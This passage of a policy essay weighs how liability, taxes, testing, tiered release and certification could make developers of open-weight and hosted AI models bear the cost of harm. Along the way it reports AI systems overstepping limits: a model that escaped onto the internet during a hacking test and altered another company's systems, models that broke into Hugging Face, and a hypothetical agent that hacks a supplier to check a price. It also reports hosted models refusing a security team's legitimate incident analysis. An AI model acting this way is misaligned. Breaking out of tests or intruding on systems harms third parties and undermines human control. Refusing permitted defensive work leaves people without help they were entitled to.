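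xAI could do something about this because it hosted the model. In January it limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers and then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The block covered all users, but only in places where such images are illegal, according to Crowell's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented. By October the company had introduced further restrictions on pornographic content for British users of its separate Grok service, as CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports. Nobody could have imposed even these partial limits on copies of a published model.

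xAI had the same control before the scandal and seems to have made little use of it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports had assessed Grok.

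The company may even have profited. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that paying Grok users could still make the images after January. In his complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, he calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". If he is right, xAI earned more by being careless, as a developer could in the ransom case. The company says it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

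Hosting did give investigators and victims a company to pursue. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. Ofcom began investigating X in January, and Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* describes other investigations by Britain's data protection authority, the European Union and California's Department of Justice. Virginia and Oregon sued in November, seeking penalties and court orders. *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women who appear in such images or to move it to Texas.

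Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI for damages and asking the High Court to order permanent technical measures that would stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Only a developer that hosts its model could obey such an order. xAI denies liability and argues that an obviously fictitious image can't breach anyone's privacy. It has also tried to place responsibility on users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

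So far the victims seem to have borne most of the burden. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok posted sexualised images of her, including some that removed her hijab. She says that when she reported them in early January, X hid them from her but left them visible to other users. The police advised her to make her account private. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) sets out these claims, which remain unproven. If they are true, she had to report the images, hire lawyers and consider withdrawing from public view because of images she never asked Grok to make.

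Eleven months after the scandal, coverage of these cases mentioned no fine and no payment to a victim. By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its global revenue, but the people in the pictures would not receive that money. Virginia's and Oregon's suits were unresolved on 2 December, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The company has had to pay lawyers and restrict its product, and it could still owe a lot of money.

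The Grok case shows that a developer with full control of a model can let it do enormous harm to strangers. Because xAI had exclusive control, it could stop the harm and the victims had somebody to sue, but neither had led to compensation by December. Grok's figures don't show that hosted models do more of this harm than published ones, because Grok had a ready audience as part of a social network, and a hosted image generator with good filters might have produced very few such images.

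### A defender that hosted models turned away

Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder people who are trying to prevent harm. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team used AI agents to analyze the intruder's recorded actions. The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the models refused its requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The safeguards apparently could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models, although Commey notes that Hugging Face did not name the providers.

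The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and completed the analysis, tracing the intrusion and identifying the affected credentials. This also kept the evidence inside the company. Z.ai, which had published the weights a month earlier, presumably earned nothing from this, so the value to Hugging Face was an external benefit. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals helped the defenders because their work looked like an attack, but it would also help an attacker.

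It's hard to say how much the model helped, because nobody has repeated the work with other tools or measured how long a closed provider would have taken to lift the block. Hugging Face also had the engineers and computers to run a large model at short notice, which a dental clinic would not have.

The incident is better evidence for letting defenders run models themselves than for publishing weights to everyone. Commey suggests two alternatives to publishing weights. A developer could give approved incident responders an unpublished model to run behind their own defences. Or a closed provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals, separate workspaces and records that nobody can secretly alter. Either arrangement would require someone to decide in advance who counts as a responder, and small organisations could easily be left out. Hugging Face recommended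 keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model of one's own in reserve.

### Marginal risk

The benefit of publishing GLM-5.2 depends partly on whether Hugging Face could have managed without it. The same comparison applies to harm. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. If someone could find the same instructions in a library, a published model that can recite them adds little risk.

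Kapoor and colleagues set out how to assess the danger that open models add. An analyst should name the threat and the people who might carry it out, establish how large the danger is without open models, and list existing defences. She should then look for evidence that open models add to the danger, consider how easily people could defend themselves against any increase, and state her assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six studies can't on their own establish that open models had increased the danger, though the gaps don't make them wrong.

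In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They found considerable marginal risk for intimate images, because fine-tuned models made the abuse easier and good defences were hard to find. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the models too, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. Security companies now rate GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at finding flaws, so someone should repeat that assessment.

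The marginal risk of a release depends on what one compares it with. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, since its safeguards can fail too. A new image model's marginal risk would be smaller compared with Grok as it was in early January than compared with a well-protected service.

Small marginal risks can also add up. If ten developers in turn publish models that each make attackers 5 per cent more effective than the last, each can truthfully say that its release changed little, but attackers end up 63 per cent more effective. Two developers with equally dangerous models could each justify publishing by pointing to the other's model, although neither danger would exist if both held back. A developer's marginal risk is therefore much more useful for judging one decision, taking everyone else's as given, than for deciding what rule all developers should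 follow.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of a release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Who would get the capability anyway

Commey refines the idea by asking who could do the same thing without the release, and how soon. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, copy a hosted model by distillation, or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many companies and volunteers who maintain software, and a lot of them have little money and no special access.

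A developer that already has a potentially dangerous model can choose among four policies in Commey's analysis:

- **Controlled access:** it hosts the model and decides who may use it.
- **A defender-first window:** it gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** it publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
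- **Minimally restricted open weights:** it publishes them at once with few safeguards.

While the developer withholds the model, the sophisticated attackers and the defenders each look for a substitute that is good enough. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate, λ (lambda). The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to a group, publishing it immediately adds, at time *t*,

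q × e^(−λt)

because the release makes a difference only if the group would otherwise still be without a substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, with *q* set to 1 for everyone, they give:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 0.61 | 0.39 |
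| Defenders | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | very long | close to 0 | close to 1 |

Releasing the weights helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers because defenders find substitutes more slowly. This holds at any date if both groups find the model equally useful. Commey also shows that if later years count for less, withholding the model gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if those attackers find substitutes faster.

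The defenders' advantage shrinks if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's baseline sets *q* at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders, so release adds 0.43 for the attackers and 0.47 for the defenders. The two additions would be equal if the model were about 28 per cent more useful to the attackers than to the defenders.

This doesn't settle whether to publish, because defenders and attackers with equal capability don't do equal amounts of good and harm. Suppose that defenders making full use of the model would prevent $100 million of harm a year, while sophisticated attackers doing the same would cause $100 million and opportunists $20 million. At the one-year mark, release prevents harm at a rate of $50 million a year but adds $39 million from sophisticated attackers and almost $20 million from opportunists, so net harm rises by about $9 million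 a year. If the opportunists were clumsier and caused only $5 million, release would reduce net harm by $6 million a year. A full estimate would also add the privacy and other benefits to ordinary users, and subtract something for the chance of an irreversible disaster.

Opportunists may also have better prospects than the table suggests. If another developer publishes a similar model within months, opportunists can download that one, so the first developer's release has added little for them by the end of the year. But this again raises the problem that two developers could each cite the other's model to play down the effect of releasing their own.

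#### When release becomes better than control

Commey uses a simplified version of the model to show that the case for publishing gets stronger as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster. There may be a rate above which publishing is better. In an invented example, publishing would let sophisticated attackers do $60 million of harm over the years if they had no other route, and its effects on everyone else would bring a net gain of $20 million. If the attackers have no other route, withholding is better by $40 million. The faster they find substitutes, the less of the $60 million withholding prevents. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, which determines how much less later years count, withholding prevents only $20 million of harm at a substitution rate of 0.70, so publishing and withholding are equally good. At any higher substitution rate, publishing is better.

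There may be no rate that justifies publishing. If its effects on everyone else had a net cost of $10 million, withholding would be better however fast the sophisticated attackers were. Commey also finds that the required rate usually falls when additional defenders are more productive. Volunteers who know different programs and languages can protect systems that a single company's security team would never look at.

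A state that already has an equivalent model is the extreme case. Withholding the weights would deny defenders a tool, while the state would still have its own model. Withholding might still be right, but only because of the opportunists and the risk of lasting damage.

#### Giving defenders a head start

Early access for defenders helps only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that selected defenders deploy their protection at a rate of 2.5 a year, or in about five months on average. With a one-year window, they would finish in time in about 70 per cent of cases. With a two-week window, the length of Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3, the chance would be about 9 per cent. If defenders were slower and attackers much faster, with rates of 0.5 and 4 a year, defenders would have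 only an 11 per cent chance even with a full year.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for giving defenders a head start. It models a contest over software flaws in which the attacker has to find a flaw and write an attack, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Because the defender has more to do, giving both sides the same better AI model doesn't help the defender and can make things worse.

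A new model can leave users exposed for longer even if it speeds up attack and defense equally. In an invented example, an attack takes 40 days to prepare and a patch takes 60, but the company replaces the program on day 60 anyway, so its users are exposed for 20 days. If a new model halves both times, the attack is ready on day 20 and the patch on day 30. Users still take 20 days to install the patch, so they are exposed for 30 days. If only the defender has the new model, the attack is ready on day 40 and users have installed the patch by day 50, so they are exposed for 10 days.

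Closed developers can give this kind of help. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. But in their game, an attacker without the new model stays a generation behind, whereas Commey's sophisticated attackers may find a substitute elsewhere. Landolt and colleagues' estimates of what AI adds at each step are also weak evidence, because they come from a panel of language models imitating experts.

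#### What the results depend on

At Commey's baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. Safeguards that experts can remove are still worth having in this model because they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, although they also make defenders' work 13 per cent less effective.

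These values are illustrative, so Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of them. Safeguarded open weights were best in 44 per cent, the defender-first window in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 7 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. With a wider range of values, safeguarded open weights were best in 33 per cent and controlled access in 32 per cent. The ranking depended at least as much on the size of the benefits from openness and the danger of keeping everything with one provider as on how fast attackers found substitutes.

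Some of the assumptions matter a great deal. Commey treats attackers' and defenders' searches for a substitute as independent, but if another developer publishes a similar model, both groups get it on the same day. Commey assumes that a substitute is either adequate or not, although a slightly worse model may be good enough for finding flaws and useless for a full attack. The analysis also leaves out attackers who learn from the defenders' work, for example by studying a patch to find the flaw it repairs. The benefits of the three policies that lead to publication stay in the same order for every combination of values.

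Commey lists what someone would have to measure before applying the model to a real release, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, how many people would attack only because an AI model was freely available, and how often hosted safeguards block legitimate defence. AISI's measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones don't provide these figures, because a model's publication date isn't the date on which a particular group can use it.

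Without such measurements, governments may have to learn from the damage. Astral Codex Ten predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars' worth of hacking damage and that governments will then ban such models. The essay recommends waiting for that damage instead of fighting for a ban now, partly because open weights offer people real independence and their defenders might be right. It concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a catastrophe might come before any modest warning. Even if the warning does come first, the first people hacked will already have been harmed, and a ban would stop new releases without recalling the copies that criminals already have.

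## Proposals to make developers bear the cost

Under existing law, a developer can escape the cost of harm if nobody can prove that it was careless, if it gave up control of the model, or if it has too little money. We can judge each proposed remedy by whether it raises χ, the share of the cost that closed and open-weight developers bear, whether it works on a developer that could not pay for a disaster, and whether it applies to developers abroad. Some proposals require safety work directly instead of raising χ.

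| Proposal | Raises χ for closed developers? | Raises χ for open-weight developers? | Works if the developer can't pay? | Reaches developers abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with insurance | Yes, mainly for accidents | Yes, if no user or modifier is at fault | Up to the insured amount | Only if they have assets or customers in the country |
| Tax on expected harm | Yes, if someone can measure the harm | Yes, but only at release | Mostly | Through companies that host their models |
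| Mandatory testing or tiered release | No, but it can stop a release | No, but it can stop a release | Yes | Through companies that host their models |
| Duties on modifiers and deployers | A little, through customers | Hardly | Depends on the deployer | Yes, through local deployers |
| Certification in exchange for legal protection | No, it lowers χ for misuse | No, and few may qualify | Hardly, since such a developer has little reason to join | Only if they join |

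### Strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

Some activities stay dangerous however carefully people do them. Under American law, someone who blasts rock with explosives or keeps a wild animal pays for the harm that results, even if he took every reasonable precaution. Weil would apply this rule, called strict liability, to frontier AI development. A negligence rule leaves victims to pay for whatever harm reasonable care doesn't prevent, which in the one-variable example was $10 million. Under strict liability the developer pays for that harm too, and no court has to decide how much care was reasonable. The developer also has a reason to consider whether a risky test is worth running at all.

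Bills in Rhode Island and New York would apply a version of this rule when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable. The developer would pay, however careful it was, if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended the conduct or was negligent. In the ransom case, the attacker intended the harm, so the bills would presumably leave the clinic and its patient with the same claims against the developer as they have now.

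The rule could matter more to an open-weight developer when its model causes harm that nobody asked for. Suppose a shopkeeper downloads an unmodified agent to manage her stock and sets it up sensibly, and it breaks into a supplier's computer to check a price. Nobody else is at fault, so the developer would pay even though it no longer controls the model. Publishing the weights would no longer let the developer avoid this kind of liability. But if someone had modified the agent and carelessly damaged its safety training, that person would be liable and might be unable to pay.

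Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, suggests a form of strict liability that also covers deliberate misuse. He would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it each liable for the whole harm, so a victim who couldn't find the attacker could collect everything from the host. In the ransom case, the host is the closed developer in the hosted version and the company that rented out the altered copy in the published version. Porcaro doesn't mention developers that only publish weights. They might bear some of the cost indirectly, because hosts would avoid models likely to get them sued, but not when the attacker runs the model at home. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to activities that threaten physical harm, so it might help the patient but not cover the clinic's lost income.

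Strict liability alone doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. If a developer worth $5 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, it counts only $5 million of the $50 million in expected annual harm. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that they pay for the whole risk through their premiums, but he accepts that some risks are too large or too closely correlated to insure.

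For those risks, he suggests that courts add punitive damages to compensation and set the amount according to the uninsurable danger the developer created. Suppose the same practices also have a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a minor accident. If courts added $450 million to the compensation for each minor accident, the developer's expected costs would rise by $45 million a year, exactly the part of the disaster's expected cost it had been ignoring. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened. Someone would also have to trace the minor accident to the developer, which is often harder when the weights are public.

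Weil would require insurance as soon as a developer starts using a model internally, and perhaps earlier, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Insuring a hosted model is easier than insuring published weights. After a year of high claims, the insurer of a hosted model can raise the premium or insist on a better filter. The insurer of published weights would have to set a price on the day of release that covers anything anyone might later do with any copy. That price could be high enough to stop the release, even if the benefits to other people were larger than the harm.

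A foreign developer without assets or customers in the country could ignore the requirement. The government could forbid local companies to host uninsured models, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading them.

### Taxes

A tax can charge a developer for harm without a victim having to sue. Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to share the costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for government oversight. Only a tax that decreases when the developer takes more care raises χ. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. This tax resembles the flat fee in the earlier example, which left safety spending unchanged.

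Faivre and Cen first work through two cases, the electricity and water that data centres use and the income that creative workers may lose. Utilities already measure electricity and water, but nobody can directly measure a model's expected harm, so a government might instead tax something it can count. A tax on computing would be the same for a safe model as for a dangerous one of the same size, and would make safety tests more expensive. A tax on each answer that a developer sells would apply to hosted models but not to most downloaded copies, so it would reward developers for publishing their weights.

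If a regulator could estimate expected harm well, it could tax that harm directly. The developer in the insurance example would owe $50 million a year, which it could afford, and the bill would fall to $25 million if better safeguards halved the risk. Because the developer would pay before any disaster, its inability to cover the damage from one would matter much less. An open-weight developer would have to pay at release for all the harm that copies of its model might ever do. But the tax depends on an accurate estimate. If the regulator thought the risk was 1 in 10,000, it would charge $5 million, and the developer would have no more reason to take care than under liability without insurance.

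Faivre and Cen acknowledge that companies might move their computing to countries with lower taxes, and that the people who end up paying may not be the ones the government meant to tax. They also think taxes may be poorly suited to violations of people's rights, such as loss of privacy. A tax does not compensate a woman whose picture someone has sexualised unless the government passes the money on to her. Taxes do have one political advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, whereas most other laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

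### Testing before release

A government could also require developers to test their models, and could block the release of those that fail. Amodei called for mandatory testing in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. The testing would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would cover hacking, biological weapons and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. In June he had asked for governments to be able to block models that fail, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*.

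The power to block a release can work even when χ is low. Take the open-weight developer that would knowingly publish a model able to break into hospital networks, because publishing was worth $30 million to it and its share of the harm was only $20 million. If a regulator can block the release until the developer removes that ability, the developer will spend up to $30 million to remove it, since it would otherwise lose the $30 million from publishing. This is true even if the developer is nearly bankrupt.

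Applying one standard to every model may still produce different results for open and closed ones. A regulator can test a hosted model with its filters running, because customers can't switch them off. Before testing published weights, the regulator would have to remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it, because users could do the same. The same model could therefore pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. Amodei thinks testing should establish whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer.

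The US government's voluntary review of frontier models "apparently excludes open weight models", according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He finds the exclusion hard to justify. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt it from the checks that apply to the older model.

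One objection is that there is little point in checking an open-weight model's safeguards, because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, by distillation or fine-tuning, and that developers should install them anyway. That is a fair point, but safeguards are much easier to remove from published weights. A better reply is that tests can also look for dangerous abilities. Once a developer has removed such an ability, restoring it is harder than getting rid of a refusal.

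MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding companies, since anyone else could download the weights from abroad. He answers that most people would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. A ban should work best for the largest models, which few people can run on their own hardware, and badly for models that run on a laptop.

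Neither Amodei nor MacCarthy thinks the United States can solve the problem alone. Amodei wants China to take part in testing and thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an engineered disease would threaten China too. MacCarthy would let foreign models into the American market only if they met American safety rules. This would give companies with American customers a reason to comply, but much less reason to a developer that publishes weights to build its reputation or weaken a rival.

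**Tiered release.** *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several levels of openness between publishing a model and withholding it. Developers would open a model further only when they had credible evidence that they could control the risks. A developer without such evidence would have to keep hosting the model, so it couldn't escape responsibility by giving up control. This depends on agreement about what counts as evidence. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025 and note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If only some countries adopted the tiers, they would delay open access only until a developer elsewhere published a similar model, which might take a few months, judging by recent releases.

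### Duties on modifiers and deployers

A government can regulate the companies that adapt a model or build it into products. American courts can reach an American hospital that uses Kimi, even though they largely can't reach Moonshot, its developer. The companies using a model also know what they are using it for, which the developer may not.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that modifiers are numerous, scattered around the world and very different from each other. Some don't know enough about the original model to judge what their changes have done, and the original developer can't foresee every change. Williams and colleagues expect governments will have to make original developers reduce the risk from modification, for example by limiting how customers can alter a model. They would reserve direct duties for modifiers who can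 still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. An open-weight developer could comply only by making harmful changes harder before it releases the weights, or by not releasing them.

Regulating only the companies downstream can make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how with a simple game between a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model. The developer moves first and brings the model to a safety level β₀. The specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay *r* for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share δ of that revenue. The two companies' profits are

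developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each of them. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose *r*, c₀ and c₁ are all $1 million and the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, which costs it $62,500. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns $250,000 in revenue and keeps $187,500 after its safety spending.

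Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can skip safety work entirely, because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist spends about $240,000 to earn $245,000, which leaves it just enough profit to stay in business. The developer earns $245,000 and spends nothing, so it is better off than before. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

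The fall in safety can be larger. With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule, by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before, so nothing changes. A minimum above 0.5 can't reduce safety, because it demands more than the companies would provide without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split of the revenue, some weak rule reduces safety, unless one company gets all of the revenue.

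Regulating both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company keeps $250,000, more than without regulation. The companies couldn't reach this result through an informal promise, because once the developer had done its half, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and keep $312,500, leaving the developer with $125,000. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

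The harmful effect of weak rules depends on customers paying more for a safer product, on the two companies sharing that revenue, and on the developer moving first, so that it can leave safety work to a specialist that has to comply. The effect does not appear in Tsoy's model. It also seems unlikely when an open-weight developer earns nothing from deployers. Because such a developer has no deployer revenue to motivate safety spending, it has no such spending to cut, but a rule for deployers also does little to make it spend more.

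### Certification in exchange for legal protection

The proposals above add to what developers must pay or do, whereas Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary exchange. A developer could opt into supervision by a private body that the government had authorised. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, victims could not sue the developer in tort over what its users did with its models. Several such bodies would compete, which Ball thinks would let people try different approaches and adapt faster than a single government regulator could.

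In the one-variable example, suppose the certificate requires $9 million of safety spending, the best amount for society. A certified developer pays nothing towards the remaining $10 million of harm, so it compares $9 million with what it would pay outside the scheme. As under the negligence rule, the two are equal when χ is one quarter. A developer with a χ of 0.04 would pay only $3 million in total outside the scheme, so it has no financial reason to join. Legal protection therefore appeals only to developers that already expect to pay for a good deal of harm.

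A body that wanted more members could lower its standard. If it required only $4 million of spending, every developer with a χ above about 0.06 would gain by joining, but $20 million of harm would remain, and victims could not recover any of it from certified developers. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. They matter a great deal because the standard replaces liability as the incentive to prevent harm.

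It is unclear how an open-weight developer would qualify. Ball acknowledges that such a developer often cannot monitor use or guarantee some of the other safeguards on his list, but he does not resolve the problem. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, though he added that this could change.

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has supported an organisation similar to FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers have to belong to FINRA, and the same requirement for AI developers would prevent them from opting out.

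California passed a milder version of the idea in Senate Bill 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the bill's source. An earlier version of the bill would have let authorised bodies certify AI systems and might have protected the developers of certified models in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

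The law as signed creates a voluntary status for auditors, called independent verification organisations, and developers don't have to hire one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit "can help mitigate legal liability for AI harms", which is less definite than the protection Ball proposed. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and bars them from checking their own earlier work. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies.

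Audits could raise χ a little for a developer that ignored a bad report, because a victim could use the report in court. But a developer that fears this can choose not to ask for an audit.

### The case for leaving open weights alone

The industry's letter against prohibiting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, is dated 24 July 2026. Nvidia's copy (2026), published that day, had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's copy (2026), from August, lists 273, by then including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign. Reports that give other totals, such as 35 or more than 70, probably date from when the list was still growing.

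The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own model or paying frontier prices. They say that competition then lowers prices, and that customers can keep control of their data and change suppliers. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers have. They also warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to pay for computing and shared training resources, avoid "premature restrictions", and deal with unlawful copying through narrow laws.

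Amodei agrees with much of this, including the points about access, competition and customer control, but he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter mainly argues against prohibition and does not address liability. A person could accept nearly all of it and still want open-weight developers to pay for more of the harm.

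AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) does address liability, and makes the stronger case. It argues that a closed developer can comply with licensing, export controls and uncertain liability rules because it controls who uses its model. An open-weight developer doesn't, so the same rules burden it more. If open models then fall behind, the public will have to rent essential technology from a few large companies, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". The essay adds that banks can also reduce the harm by blocking suspicious payments, and companies that make synthetic DNA can do so by checking their orders.

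AI Frontiers would allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that could not be reduced at lower cost in another way. Suppose a release would bring $50 million in benefits, and a speculative estimate gives it a 2 per cent chance of causing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, which would count against publishing if the estimate were reliable. AI Frontiers would give the estimate less weight because so little supports it. Özcan and colleagues worry about waiting for stronger evidence, since the best evidence may arrive only after the model has been published and can't be withdrawn. The two positions are still closer than their language suggests, because AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and record their reasons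 for publishing.

Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, questions how much safety exclusive control provides. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. He argues that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears "were never customers". Anthropic's biological and hacking cases count against the second claim, since the people it banned had been using Claude. His stronger argument is that most developers of the strongest open-weight models are outside Washington's reach. The best Chinese open-weight models are ahead of the best American ones, so a rule that stopped only American releases would hold back models weaker than those anyone can already download from China.

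The objection that strict rules would protect closed developers from competition is also partly right, because a rich company can pay for testing, insurance and certification more easily than a startup can. But a developer can now reduce its liability by publishing weights and giving up control. Making it pay for harm it could have prevented before release would remove that advantage over closed developers, rather than give them a new one. Requiring it to monitor downloaded copies would be unfair, because it has no way to do so.

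Anthropic, like the signatories, has a commercial interest in the policies it favours. AI Central's *Cui Bono* points out that Anthropic's proposals for chip controls and action against distillation would protect its investment in closed models.

### American policy in 2026

The release of Kimi K3 set off the campaign behind the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was then considering actions including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models by distillation. Amodei opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because those companies are unlikely to be planning attacks. MacCarthy thinks the industry's campaign partly explains why the voluntary review leaves out open models.

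In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). If the law covered every copy of a model, developers could not publish weights and still comply. Legislation to impose sanctions advanced the same month, AI Central reports.

At the end of September, Trump announced that leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" their AI development. Newsom criticised him the next day for not passing comprehensive federal rules, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Neither the kill-switch bill nor the sanctions legislation is known to have become law by December 2026. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress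 ends in January 2027.
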